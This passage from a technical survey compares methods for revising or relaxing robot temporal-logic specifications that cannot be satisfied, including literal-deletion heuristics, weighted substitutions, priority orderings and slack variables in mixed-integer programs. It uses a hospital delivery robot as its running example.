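The core of the argument is short. Suppose the heuristic's route and the best route split once, meet again at a node, and are identical from there on. Let *A* be the heuristic's set at the meeting point, *O* the set of the best route there, and *C* the literals that the common remainder needs. The heuristic keeps the smaller set, so |*A*| ≤ |*O*|. It follows that

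|*A* ∪ *C*| ≤ |*A*| + |*C*| ≤ |*O*| + |*C*| ≤ 2 |*O* ∪ *C*|.

The last step holds because neither *O* nor *C* can be larger than their union.

This covers fewer cases than the wording of the theorem suggests. The chain of junctions is also planar and acyclic, but its routes repeatedly split and rejoin. After the third junction, the heuristic has deleted four literals while the best route requires deleting only three, so the inequality |*A*| ≤ |*O*| no longer holds. A plan for an infinite task ends in a loop, which an acyclic graph cannot contain, so the bound can apply only to the path leading to the loop. In his dissertation, Kim claims the factor of 2 only "in some cases".

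### Results on random graphs

To see how the heuristic performs on less contrived problems, Kim and colleagues compared it with a brute-force search that tries combinations of deletions until one works. They generated random acyclic graphs for the robot's environment and for the specification, and added loops at the end points to make infinite plans possible. They ran 200 instances of each size and gave the brute-force search 8 hours. The table shows five of the six sizes. The ratio compares the number of literals the heuristic deleted with the smallest possible number.

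| Nodes in the product | Brute force finished | Heuristic finished | Average time, heuristic | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | 200 | 0.061 s | 1.333 |
| 100 | 198 | 200 | 0.076 s | 1.125 |
| 196 | 171 | 200 | 0.188 s | 1 |
| 324 | 158 | 200 | 0.669 s | 1.2 |
| 529 | 137 | 200 | 1.88 s | 1 |

The worst ratio, 1.333, occurred on the smallest graphs and means four deletions where three would have been enough. The algorithm is much faster than brute force, which took 36 minutes on average at 529 nodes, counting only the runs that finished.

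However, the ratios look better than they should because Kim and colleagues could compute them only on instances where the brute-force search finished. At 529 nodes, that search never returned more than five deletions, while the heuristic's largest answer was 30. That answer came from one of the 63 instances without a known optimum, so it could be optimal or far too large. Kim and colleagues also point out that random graphs are unlikely to contain structures like the deliberately constructed chain of junctions.

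A second experiment tested how large a problem the Python prototype could handle. With about 10,000 nodes, it solved nine out of ten instances in 76 s on average. With 60,025 nodes, it solved two out of ten and needed almost two hours for each. Kim and colleagues take this as roughly the prototype's limit and expect a version in C to be much faster.

### From deleted literals back to the user's task

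In the paper's planning examples, the answers are easy to understand as long as the automaton is small. One specification asks for object 2 to arrive at a location after object 1, but forbids object 1 from being there until object 2 arrives. The logic allows this if both objects arrive at the same moment, but in the robot's model only one object can move at a time. The heuristic takes 0.038 s to propose dropping the condition that object 1 must reach the location, so object 1 stays where it is.

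In a larger case, a robot drives on a small road network with three sites for gathering data and two for uploading it. It must visit the gathering sites in a fixed order, upload after each visit, and avoid certain stretches of road on the way. The product has 36,824 states and 350,114 edges. After 15 min 35 s, the heuristic returned a revision that removes one gathering site, *g*₃, from the condition on a transition.

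The name *g*₃ occurs many times in the original formula, so the user could not yet tell from this advice what to change. Kim and colleagues had to modify the program that translates LTL into automata so that it numbered every occurrence. They could then trace the deleted literal to two rules in the formula, one requiring the robot to visit *g*₃ before the other sites and one requiring it to gather new data after an upload.

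In another case, two robots gather data and recharge their batteries while they upload. The product has 65,966 states, more than the supposed limit of the prototype, but the heuristic solved it in 24 min 23 s. The running time evidently depends on more than the size of the graph. The advice was to delete a condition that the second robot be at its upload site, which again came from two places in the formula. Waiting fifteen or twenty-five minutes may be acceptable for an engineer preparing a mission that will run for weeks, but not for a nurse waiting for medicine.

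### Substitutions with a price

Deleting a condition can be a poor compromise when a substitute is available. If the supermarket is closed, most people would rather get bread from a bakery than go without. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) lets the user list acceptable substitutions and deletions in advance, each with a penalty.

They turn this list into a *weighted edit system*, an automaton that maps the robot's actions to the actions the specification accepts in their place. For the hospital errand, a rule could count a handover at a locker beside the pharmacy as a handover in the ward, with a penalty of 5. This rule is a relaxation because the original delivery is still accepted without penalty.

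The planner searches the product of the robot's model, the edit system and the specification automaton. Each use of a rule adds that rule's penalty to the path's total, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the plan with the lowest total. Kamale and colleagues call one version of their task the "minimum revision problem", but it involves replacing symbols in the robot's behaviour, unlike the NP-complete problem of deleting literals. In the three-cell corridor, a rule that ignores the ban with a penalty of 1 per step would give a total of 3, where Kim and colleagues count a single deletion.

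An edit system could also count a deletion only at the first cell, by recording in its state that the deletion has already been counted. But tracking *k* such deletions separately may require 2ᵏ states, so counting shared deletions exactly would bring back the exponential growth that the additive weights avoid.

Memory also lets a rule replace a whole group of steps. In one example, a self-driving car has to stay at a place T1 for two time units, but it can reach only a part of T1 where parking is forbidden. If the planner substitutes one step at a time, the car passes through T1 for one unit and spends the other at the substitute, T2, so it doesn't complete the two-unit stay at either place. With a rule for the whole stay, the car spends both units at T2.

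Kamale and Vasile (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend this to teams of identical robots. A product that tracked every robot would grow exponentially with team size. They therefore combine only the specification and the edit system into one automaton and use a mixed-integer program to decide how many robots move along each edge of the map at each stage of the task.

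In the main example, 30 robots collect samples, monitor regions and upload data on a map with 20 locations. The team can do everything if it has 7 minutes for the first stage. If it has only 6, there isn't enough time for three minutes of sampling at one of the sites, so the program replaces it with samples from two other sites at a penalty of 5. When an entire zone is closed, the program makes two substitutions. It leaves another part of the mission unchanged, even though some of that part's regions are now out of reach, because the formula already included an alternative.

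Even with three robots, the method took about 30 s on each of two specifications that needed a revision. Adding robots to an already large team hardly changes the running time (Kamale and Vasile tested up to 400), but the time grows exponentially with the number of atomic propositions. This version allows substitutions but not deletions, and it accepts no negated propositions. An engineer therefore has to enforce "stay out of the corridor" by removing the corridor from the map, and the program then cannot revise that rule.

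A later version, *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025), allows deletions again and is meant for much larger maps. It plans for a single robot and builds only the parts of the product that the search visits. The search uses A\*, a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm that first explores nodes with a low estimated total cost. It estimates the remaining cost as the distance to acceptance in the combined automaton, multiplied by a factor that the user has to tune.

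A\* guarantees a minimum-cost plan only if the estimate is never too high, and a large factor can make it too high. On a road network of New York City with 378,040 nodes, the search for one mission with substitutions took 521 s instead of 2,957 s without estimates, but the plan's cost was 21% higher. For another mission, the search took 68 s instead of 234 s, and the cost rose by less than 0.1%. In one series of runs on a test grid, no plan's cost exceeded about 1.5 times the optimum, but Kamale and colleagues leave proving a bound to future work.

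The planner minimises the route length plus the weighted penalties, with the weight set to 1 in all the tests. In the New York missions, the penalty for a substitution was 3 or 5 while route lengths were in the tens of thousands, so the penalties had almost no influence on the choice of plan. Kamale and colleagues want relaxations only where they are necessary, but minimising this sum does not ensure that. A planner that follows the formula will swap the supermarket for a bakery whenever doing so shortens the route by more than the penalty, even if the supermarket is open.

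## Deciding which requirement gives way

A planner that adds penalties for broken rules to route length trades rule violations against longer drives at a fixed rate. Every search for the "smallest" revision depends on a similar choice, because someone has to decide how a loss on one requirement compares with a loss on another. Counting deleted literals is also such a choice, since it gives every literal equal weight.

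### How the measure decides the answer

Suppose the user of the hospital robot declares the pickup (P) and the handover in the ward (R) to be hard requirements. The robot can take the dry route and hand over 20 s late, or take the wet corridor and be on time. Each plan breaks one requirement, so counting broken requirements gives a tie.

A *weighted sum* assigns a penalty to each loss and adds the penalties up. If each second of delay has a penalty of 1 and entering the wet corridor has a penalty of 10, a dry route that adds 20 seconds totals 20 and the corridor totals 10, so the robot drives over the wet floor. This choice follows from two penalties that may have looked sensible separately, even though nobody decided that saving 20 seconds was worth the risk of a skid among patients.

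A penalty above 20 for entering the corridor would keep the robot out of it on this errand, but might not on the next one. For example, the penalty could be 40 and the next errand could add requirement C, that the robot be back at its dock by 90 s. On the dry route, the robot hands over at 80 s and returns at 125 s, which is 20 s late for D and 35 s late for C. Through the corridor, it hands over in time and returns at 95 s, which is 5 s late for C.

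| Measure | Dry route | Wet corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requirements broken | 2 (D and C) | 2 (W and C) | Tie |
| Weighted sum | 20 + 35 = 55 | 40 + 5 = 45 | Corridor |
| Largest single sacrifice | 35 | 40 | Dry route |
| Strict priority order, W first | Keeps W | Breaks W | Dry route |

A penalty of 40 no longer keeps the robot out of the corridor, because the penalties for the two delays add up to more than 40. The *largest single sacrifice* method compares plans only by the largest penalty in each. It favours the dry route here, but with the original penalty of 10 it would have favoured the corridor too. A *strict priority order* compares plans on the highest-ranked requirement and uses each lower rank only to break ties. With W ranked highest, no time saving can justify entering the corridor.

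### Putting prices on literals

The choice between a sum and a maximum also affects how hard the search is. Kim compares the two on specification automata, in work he first published with Fainekos in 2014. The user gives each literal a number, higher for those that matter more, and the program looks for the set of deletions with the smallest total or the smallest maximum.

Minimizing the total weight of the literals is NP-complete, because when every weight is 1 the problem is the same as minimizing their number. That problem is hard because edges can share literals, and a shared literal counts only once. Minimizing the largest weight is easy because repeating a literal doesn't change the maximum, so Dijkstra's algorithm can find an exact answer while keeping only one number at each node.

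Kim tried both measures on the road network with three data-gathering sites, where the unweighted search had proposed dropping a visit to *g*₃. He gave the three sites weights of 3, 4 and 5, the upload sites 20 and the road intersections 1. The same weight applied whether a literal required the robot to be at a place or to stay away from it. Minimising the sum led the program to delete two prohibitions, with a total weight of 4. One of them had kept the robot off a stretch of road that the user wanted it to avoid, and the new plan uses that stretch. As with the wet corridor, the program deleted this prohibition because its weight was low. When Kim raised the weight of the intersection prohibitions from 1 to 10, the program went back to deleting *g*₃, which had a weight of 5.

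With the first set of weights, minimising the maximum produced four deletions, the largest with a weight of 3. Minimising the sum produced only two deletions, also with a maximum of 3, so the longer list gained nothing. The maximum is unaffected by any additional deletions with lower weights. On random graphs with 196 nodes, minimising the maximum deleted 3.8 literals on average, against 2.3 for minimising the sum, and the total weight was up to 5.6 times as high. Minimising the sum produced a largest weight up to 2.2 times as high as necessary. Kim concludes that either measure can be the right one, depending on the application.

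For the sum, he had to use a heuristic like the one for counting literals. An exact search finished within two hours on 199 of the 200 largest graphs, and on these the heuristic's total was at most 15% too high. On graphs with 100 nodes, the total was up to 62% too high, but only 0.3% too high on average.

### Strict priority and its price

*What to Do When You Can't Do It All* combines a hard mission with a list of *n* soft requirements in order of importance. It turns the ranking into weights by assigning a penalty of *n*ⁿ⁻ⁱ for breaking the requirement of rank *i*. With four requirements, the penalties are 64, 16, 4 and 1. Breaking the lower three together adds up to only 21, so the planner never breaks the first requirement to satisfy the others.

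Converting a strict ranking into fixed penalties works because each requirement is either kept or broken, which limits the total penalty from lower-ranked requirements. A delay measured in seconds has no such limit. Unless someone caps the delay, no fixed penalty for breaking the corridor requirement can reproduce a strict ranking, and the planner has to compare the ranks one by one.

The algorithm builds a product of the robot's model, the mission's automaton and an automaton for each soft requirement. The loop at the end of a plan can only run through nodes that can all reach each other, so the algorithm divides the product into groups of such nodes, picks the group that allows the lowest-cost loop, and builds a route to it. This guarantees the lowest possible cost. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the product, but every soft requirement multiplies that size.

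The plan may be longer than necessary, because finding the shortest plan among those with the lowest penalty is NP-hard, even approximately. On random graphs, plans averaged slightly more than twice the shortest length.

In one test, a hospital robot repeatedly delivers first-aid items to two departments and medicine to the pharmacy. Its third-ranked soft requirement is never to carry both kinds of goods together, and its fourth is always to take both when leaving the warehouse. These conflict on every trip, so the planner keeps the third and gives up the fourth. It also gives up the second, for a total penalty of 16 + 1 = 17. Finding this plan took 201.5 s. In a different test, swapping the last two of six preferences changed which ones the robot satisfied. Replanning took 0.02 s because the planner could reuse the product, so a user can try several rankings quickly once the planner has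 found the first plan.

The disadvantage of a strict order is that the smallest gain on a high-ranked requirement outweighs any loss on those below it. With W on top, the robot would accept an hour's delay to avoid a single metre of wet floor. If the medicine is urgent, the delay could do far more harm than crossing the wet floor. Treating W as either kept or broken causes another problem. Once the robot has to cross a corner of the corridor, W is broken, and the planner has no further reason to keep the crossing short.

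Measuring how long a violation lasts avoids this second problem. Tumova and colleagues did so for ranked safety rules in 2013. According to *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, when rules conflict, their method looks for a route to the destination that breaks only the less important ones, for as short a time as possible. In the hospital errand, the wet route breaks W for the 15 s the robot spends in the corridor. If D becomes the rule "after 60 s, the delivery is always complete", the dry route breaks it for 20 s. The robot would therefore take the wet route if only duration counted, but it takes the dry route because W ranks above D.

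Ranking a soft requirement highest does not make it hard. Suppose delivery is a hard requirement and W is the highest-ranked soft one. If all dry routes to the ward were closed, the robot would enter the corridor, because every remaining plan breaks W. If W were also hard, the planner would report failure. For a rule that protects people, whether it is hard or soft may matter more than any choice of weights.

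### When only goals or only obstacles can give way

Some kinds of planning settle in advance which requirements can change. In over-subscription planning, the limit on time or another resource is fixed, so only the goals can give way. In the hospital errand, the 60 s deadline would therefore be hard. The user gives each goal a value but need not say how many seconds it is worth.

Trying every subset of *n* goals would mean solving 2ⁿ planning problems. Smith instead estimates the resources needed to reach goals and uses these estimates to build an orienteering problem, in which a traveller tries to collect as much value as possible on a limited route. An ordinary planner then uses the solution as a guide to which goals to pursue and in what order. This method is heuristic, so it does not guarantee the best subset.

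Giving each goal its own value can also produce a useless plan. The hospital robot can visit either the pharmacy or the ward within 60 s without using the corridor, but not both. If each visit has its own value, the planner picks the more valuable one, even though neither visit helps the patient without the other.

In *minimum constraint removal*, a planner looks for the fewest geometric constraints, such as obstacles, whose removal would open a path from start to goal (Hauser, 2013, *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*). The obstacles may be objects that a robot can push aside. Erickson and LaValle (2013), in *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem*, also consider doors that a robot can open and rough ground that it can cross with a penalty.

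An obstacle that the robot meets several times counts only once, just as a shared literal does, and this again makes the problem NP-hard. But Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* that for *n* obstacles without holes in a plane, an exact answer can be found in polynomial time if it removes fewer than (*n* + 1)/3 of them. With 20 obstacles, this covers answers that remove up to six.

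For larger problems, the same researchers propose a heuristic in *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (2026). It searches from the start and the goal at once and collects obstacles that both searches run into, until removing the collected set would open a path. It then checks whether removing only some of the obstacles in each set it has found would also open a path. In one example, the sets contain five and four obstacles, and the best answer is to remove just two obstacles from the set of five.

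The heuristic found the smallest set of obstacles to remove on three of six test problems. On the others it removed at most 31.25% more obstacles than necessary, and it was between 3.4 and 33.7 times as fast as exact search. It has no worst-case guarantee. In a test with a robot arm reaching into clutter, it selected two objects, while a greedy search selected seven. This cut the total computing time, including planning the arm's motion, from 84.72 s to 30.59 s.

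Every removal counts as 1 here, so removing a chair counts as much as removing an occupied bed. Hauser (2013), in *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning*, instead minimises how far the obstacles have to move. That measure distinguishes nudging a chair from carrying it out of the room, but it does not account for the person in the bed.

### A revised specification or a plan that breaks the original

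The heuristic of Kim and colleagues returns a changed specification, and a planner can then find a plan that satisfies it. Guo and Dimarogonas (2013), in *Reconfiguration in Motion Planning of Single- and Multi-agent Systems*, point out that several plans may satisfy the changed specification, some closer to the original task than others. They therefore look for the closest plan and derive the revised specification from it.

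Their planner may use any transition of the specification automaton, even when the robot does not meet its condition. The price of a step is

travel cost + α × distance,

where the distance is the number of propositions that would have to change from true to false, or from false to true, to make the step legal. The parameter α sets the penalty for departing from the task. Since the prices of the steps simply add up, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest plan exactly. Wherever this plan takes an illegal step, the program extends the automaton just enough to permit it.

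Applied to the original hospital errand, with seconds as the travel cost and no hard requirements, this measure gives an absurd answer:

| Plan | Price |
|---|---|
| Late handover by the dry route | 80 + α |
| Handover in the ward through the corridor (three cells of 5 m) | 50 + 3α |
| Handover in the ward without the pickup | 45 + α |
| Handover at the pharmacy | 20 + α |
| Handover at the dock without the pickup | 2α |

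If α is below 20, the robot never leaves its dock. If α is above 20, it collects the medicine and hands it over at the pharmacy. No value of α gets the medicine to the ward, because a single α cannot express that the place of delivery matters more than the time.

Guo and Dimarogonas use separate weights when several robots have tasks that depend on each other, and they note that the parts of one robot's task could also have separate weights. In their simulation, robot 1 has to collect goods from robot 4, but each has a different unloading place. With a high α and equal weights, robot 4 makes a detour and both complete their tasks. If robot 4's task has a weight of zero, robot 4 skips its own unloading place and its travel cost falls from 48 to 21. With a lower α and equal weights, the robots do not meet, even though a plan that satisfies both tasks exists, because travel is then penalized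 more than failure.

Whether the program returns a specification or a plan also matters after the robot has set off. Suppose the deadline in the hospital errand has been revised to 80 s, and somebody then unlocks a door that shortens the route from the pharmacy to the ward to 40 m. The robot could now meet the original deadline, but the revised specification no longer requires it to. A planner that kept the original specification and searched again for the plan that violates it least would find one that satisfies it completely.

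A user can read and approve a revised specification before the robot starts, but the specification may permit more than the user expects. For example, deleting ¬*corridor* from the transition loaded → loaded lets the robot drive up and down the corridor any number of times while it carries the medicine, whereas a plan would show a single crossing.

### Trade-offs when the robot may fail

So far, each plan has either satisfied or broken a requirement with certainty. *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* (Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2016) considers robots whose movements can go wrong. Its model, a Markov decision process, gives the probability of each outcome of an action. A robot may then be able to meet a specification but be too likely to fail.

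In one example, a robot has to carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them and without entering the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, so the robot succeeds with a probability of only 0.6. The user sets a cost of 1 for treating the bedroom as the common room and a cost of 10 for treating another room as the kitchen. Going through the bedroom then raises the probability of success to 1, at a cost of 1.

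The program keeps probability and cost separate. It computes a *Pareto curve*, which shows the lowest expected cost of violation for each probability of success, and the user picks a point on it. Points between the two plans usually require the robot to choose between them at random. A robot that chose the bedroom half the time would succeed with probability 0.8 at an expected cost of 0.5. This may be harmless for a rule about bedrooms, but the average makes it easy to miss that the robot breaks the rule completely on about half its trips.

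In a larger simulation, a robot must visit three regions in order without hitting an obstacle. Without violations, it succeeds with probability 0.36. Allowing violations with an expected cost of 1.9 raises the probability to 0.88, and an expected cost of 4.0 raises it to 0.99. At 5.7 the probability reaches 1, but only because the robot stays where it started and counts that place as all three regions. Since the robot can succeed without doing any of the original task, a user has to check its behaviour at each expected cost as well as the probability of success.

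Building the models for this task and another took 13 s and 21 s, respectively, and computing each curve took less than 2 s. The model can grow exponentially with the number of substitutions the user allows.

### Where the weights come from

In all the weighted methods above, a user or designer has to supply the weights, possibly a great many of them. Kim allows a different weight for each literal on each transition, but in his road example he gives all occurrences of the same literal one weight. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska define a weight for replacing any proposition with any other. The seven propositions in their simulation allow 42 such replacements. The user assigns weights to only three of these for one task and four for the other, and rules out the rest.

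Even a short list of penalties is hard to get right, because a penalty is meaningless without its unit and context. The penalties in the New York road tests of Kamale and colleagues were too small to matter compared with the route lengths. In the hospital errand, a corridor penalty of 40 was high enough until the user added a return time. A ranking needs no units, but the user must still compare requirements before anyone knows which of them will clash or by how much.

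Choosing between plans may be easier than choosing a weight. Guo and Dimarogonas ran their two-robot example with a range of weights, found six different plans, and presented three of them with their travel costs and their distances from each robot's task. A user can pick from such a list without seeing α.

Choices like these also help determine the weights. A user who prefers the dry route at a delay of 20 s values keeping out of the corridor at more than 20 s. If the same user would send the robot through the corridor to save five minutes, the weight is between 20 and 300 s, and further questions could narrow the range. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* named learning soft requirements as future work in 2020, but the 2025 planner of Kamale and colleagues still takes its penalties from the user. If the user refuses the corridor however long the delay, no finite weight fits, and the rule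 belongs at the top of a strict order or among the hard requirements.

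## Extending deadlines and widening regions

A user who would never let the robot take the wet corridor may still accept medicine that arrives a little late or is handed over a few metres short of the ward. Deleting the deadline or the place of delivery would allow much longer delays or a handover much farther away. In STL, both are expressed as numbers, so a planner can relax them only as much as the errand needs, with a penalty for each second or metre.

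### Turning a formula into a mixed-integer program

The usual tool is the same kind of mixed-integer linear program used for the diagnosis. The hospital robot's task shows how a formula becomes such a program. If the route is fixed as dock, pharmacy, dry route, ward, the robot automatically satisfies P and W. The distance left to the ward after *k* seconds, *d*ₖ, starts at *d*₀ = 80, and because the robot moves at 1 m/s, *d*ₖ₊₁ ≥ *d*ₖ − 1. The remaining requirement is ◇[0,60] (*d* ≤ 0), which means that the robot is in the ward, and can hand over, at some moment in the first 60 seconds.

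Each elementary condition gets a 0/1 variable for every time step. Here *z*ₖ = 1 means that the robot is in the ward at second *k*, and one inequality enforces this:

*d*ₖ ≤ *M*(1 − *z*ₖ)

*M* is a constant larger than any distance on the map, say 100. If *z*ₖ is 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the robot has to be in the ward. If *z*ₖ is 0, the right-hand side is 100 and the inequality holds everywhere on the map. A second inequality forces *z*ₖ to be 1 whenever the robot is in the ward. Without it, the solver could satisfy a rule such as "stay out of the ward" by setting *z*ₖ to 0 while the robot was inside.

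Larger subformulas get 0/1 variables too, and linear constraints tie them to the variables of their parts:

| Subformula | Constraints on its variable *z* |
|---|---|
| not φ | *z* = 1 − *z*(φ) |
| φ₁ and … and φₘ | *z* ≤ *z*(φᵢ) for every *i*; *z* ≥ 1 − *m* + the sum of all *z*(φᵢ) |
| φ₁ or … or φₘ | *z* ≥ *z*(φᵢ) for every *i*; *z* ≤ the sum of all *z*(φᵢ) |
| always φ, from step *a* to *b* | "and" over the steps *a* to *b* |
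| eventually φ, from step *a* to *b* | "or" over the steps *a* to *b* |

Finally, the program sets the variable of the whole formula to 1. For the errand, this means *z*₀ + … + *z*₆₀ ≥ 1. But the robot still has at least 20 m to go after 60 s, so all 61 variables have to be 0, and the program is infeasible.

*Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) applies this encoding to self-driving cars. Planning 2 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s for a scene with three requirements takes 1,321 constraints and 1,029 variables. The solver needs about 0.1 s when a plan exists.

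The constant *M* must be large enough not to rule out plans that the robot could carry out, but a very large *M* causes rounding problems, because solvers accept values very close to a whole number. With *M* = 10,000,000, a solver that accepts 0.99999 as 1 would also accept a handover 100 m from the ward.

Ghosh and colleagues encode each condition as a margin, the amount by which the robot meets it, rather than a yes or no. The margin is negative if the robot fails. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. In the errand, the best possible margin is −20 m.

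### Letting a threshold move

A slack variable *s* ≥ 0 measures how far the robot may miss a threshold:

*d*ₖ ≤ *M*(1 − *z*ₖ) + *s*

The robot now only has to come within *s* metres of the ward. If the program minimises a penalty weight times *s*, the solution is *s* = 20, and the robot hands over 20 metres short of the ward after 60 seconds. The change adds one variable, and the program remains linear.

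Without an upper limit, slack can cancel a requirement. With *s* = 80, the robot could hand over at its dock. Wu and Lyu therefore cap every slack in advance. If a car must stay 2 m from another road user and the cap is 1 m, no repair can bring it closer than 1 m.

Distance here is measured along the dry route. If an engineer instead describes the ward as a rectangle on the floor plan and widens it in all directions, the new region may include a room behind a wall, where nobody can collect the medicine.

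### Adding slack only where requirements clash

Adding slack to every inequality would let the solver weaken requirements that have nothing to do with the failure. Ghosh and colleagues restrict the slack to the requirements that their diagnosis has implicated:

1. **Diagnose.** They set the original objective, such as saving fuel, aside and trace an irreducibly inconsistent set of inequalities back to conditions in the formula.
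2. **Choose what may change.** The designer can give each of these conditions a weight. A condition with a weight of zero gets no slack and stays hard. The vehicle's dynamics never get any.
3. **Add slack.** Every inequality that comes from a chosen condition gets its own slack variable, one for each time step.
4. **Solve.** The solver minimises the weighted sum of the slacks. If there is still no solution, the program goes back to step 1 and looks for further clashes.
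5. **Write the slack back.** The threshold of each condition moves by the largest slack that the condition needed at any time step.
6. **Plan.** The solver restores the original objective and computes the control inputs for the repaired task.

In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, two cars must not share a one-metre box at an intersection. If only the box may change, the repair moves one edge from −0.5 m to −0.24 m and another from 0.5 m to 0.43 m, for a total slack of 0.33. If the designer keeps the box and lets the acceleration limits change, the controlled car's minimum acceleration falls from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s², a slack of 0.82. Ghosh and colleagues call the second repair suboptimal because its slack is larger. But 0.33 is in metres and 0.82 is in metres per second squared, so the ranking depends on the choice of units.

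They also conclude that the cars will not collide after the first repair, but this doesn't follow, because the program checks the positions only every 0.2 s. If the controlled car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it is just outside the smaller box at 1.0 s, and the other car has just left the box at 1.2 s. Both cars are inside for most of the time in between, and at about 1.06 s their positions are only 0.2 m apart. No other permitted acceleration avoids an overlap. The second repair is much safer by this test, since the cars share the original box for only about 0.01 s.

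The slacks can also give a new time interval. In another example, a car starts from rest but has to drive at 0.5 m/s or more at all times, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². The speed requirement needs slacks of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.11 at the first three time steps and none after that. Using the largest slack to relax the threshold lowers the minimum speed to −0.01 m/s, which leaves almost nothing of the requirement. Changing the interval instead keeps the minimum at 0.5 m/s but applies it only from 0.6 s onwards.

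The program finds this interval by searching for the longest part of the original one in which all the slacks are zero. This works for an "always" but not for the late delivery, because the robot reaches the ward after the original 60 seconds are over.

### What the guarantees cover

Ghosh and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete. Soundness means that the repaired formula is feasible and no smaller change of the same kind would be enough. Completeness means that if some change to the thresholds or time intervals makes the task feasible, the algorithm finds a minimal such change.

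Both claims concern numbers in a formula whose structure stays the same. They apply to the mixed-integer program, with its time steps and limited horizon, so they don't cover what happens between two steps. They also apply only to the moment when planning failed. These controllers plan a short distance ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again, so a repaired task can become infeasible again later.

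The change may not be minimal, as claimed, because the solver minimises the sum of the slacks over all time steps, while the new threshold depends on the largest one. Suppose a robot needs to gain 0.6 m. It could exceed its speed limit by 0.6 m/s for one second or by 0.2 m/s for three seconds. The slacks add up to 0.6 either way, so the solver may return either plan. But the first raises the limit by 0.6 m/s, three times as much as necessary. The proof does not account for this difference. A single slack variable shared by all time steps, as in Wu and Lyu's program, avoids this problem.

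Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that finding the longest possible time interval would require making as many of the slacks zero as possible. They minimise the sum of the slacks instead because this takes less computation.

### Three repairs in practice

In the three case studies of Ghosh and colleagues, the algorithm proposed these repairs:

| Task | Why no plan exists | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
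| Changing lanes | A car from behind would hit the controlled car before it has changed lanes | Acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5, speed limit from 1 to 1.54 |
| Turning left | The light turns red while the car waits in the intersection | Acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9, speed limit from 1 to 2.42 |
| Restoring power in an aircraft | Slow switches leave a circuit without power for 160 ms, and the limit is 100 ms | Either assume that switches take at most 40 ms instead of 80 ms, or allow 160 ms |

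In the left turn, the traffic-light rules were hard constraints, so the repair could change only the car's limits. The repaired car turns before the oncoming traffic arrives, with an acceleration limit almost twelve times the original. If the original limit was set for passenger comfort, the designer can decide whether to raise it. If it described what the engine can do, the car cannot carry out the new plan, and the limit should have been part of the dynamics, where the repair could not have added slack to it.

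The aircraft repair took 326 s because the controller has to work for every combination of switch delays. The program alternates between choosing control inputs and searching for delays that would make them fail. If it reaches its maximum number of rounds, it returns "unknown" and the guarantees do not apply. Of the two repairs, allowing 160 ms changes what the circuit has to withstand. The other repair is valid only if somebody installs faster switches or shows that the existing ones are fast enough.

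### Why a deadline is harder to move

The distance to the ward appears in an inequality, so slack can be added to it, but a deadline only determines which variables appear in the sum *z*₀ + … + *z*₆₀ ≥ 1. Moving the deadline to 80 s requires the variables *z*₆₁ to *z*₈₀, so the program has to cover a longer period before anyone knows how long an extension is needed. Adding slack to the sum would not help, because a slack of 1 would satisfy the inequality without any delivery, and the slack would be 1 whether the robot came a second late or never.

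For a single delivery, the program can measure the delay by selecting one handover time. It gets another 0/1 variable *y*ₖ for each second, with *y*ₖ ≤ *z*ₖ, and exactly one of these variables has to be 1. The delay *t* then satisfies

*t* ≥ 0·*y*₀ + 1·*y*₁ + … + 80·*y*₈₀ − 60.

This is still linear, because the times 0 to 80 are constants. But each additional second adds 0/1 variables, which can make the search much longer, whereas widening the region added only one continuous variable.

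Whether it makes more sense to relax times or distances depends on the task. Wu and Lyu prefer to relax distances, since a shorter "always" leaves a period in which the rule doesn't apply at all. That is a good reason when the rule keeps a car away from pedestrians. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, consider tasks where relaxing time makes more sense, such as handling an object at a fixed place, which a robot cannot do from half a metre away. In the drone system of Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation*, a language model makes this choice for each conflict.

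### Measuring how far a time interval has moved

Buyukkocak and Aksaray keep all regions fixed and change only the time intervals. An "eventually" may start earlier or end later, and an "always" may start later or end earlier. The user sets a tolerance γ as a share of the interval's length. The relaxation of each subtask is then a number between 0 and 1:

- For an "eventually", it is the extension divided by γ times the length of the interval.
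- For an "always", it is the total time cut from both ends divided by γ times the length.

If the necessary change exceeds the tolerance, the relaxation is 1 and the program removes the subtask. For requirements joined by "and", the program minimises the average of their relaxations.

The interval from 0 to 60 s contains 61 one-second steps. With γ = 1, a delivery that is 20 s late has a relaxation of 20/61, or about 0.33. With γ = 0.25, the deadline can move by at most 15 s, so the program would drop the delivery. A user who sets a tight tolerance to protect the deadline could therefore lose the whole task.

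The program measures these changes with counters. If *z*ₜ is 1 when a condition holds at step *t*, the number of steps for which it has held without a break is

*l*ₜ = *z*ₜ(*l*ₜ₋₁ + 1).

One counter goes up by 1 at each success and resets to 0 at each failure. A second counter does the same backwards in time. For an "always", the program reads both counters at the middle of the interval, and together they give the length of the unbroken run of successes around that point. For an "eventually", similar counters count the steps between the ends of the interval and the nearest success.

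In the main test, a simulated robot had to visit region A between 32 and 42 s, stay in C from 47 to 67 s, and visit B between 77 and 87 s. It could not do all three. The program moved the start of A's interval to 28 s, the start of C's to 53 s and the end of B's to 89 s, for an average relaxation of 0.277.

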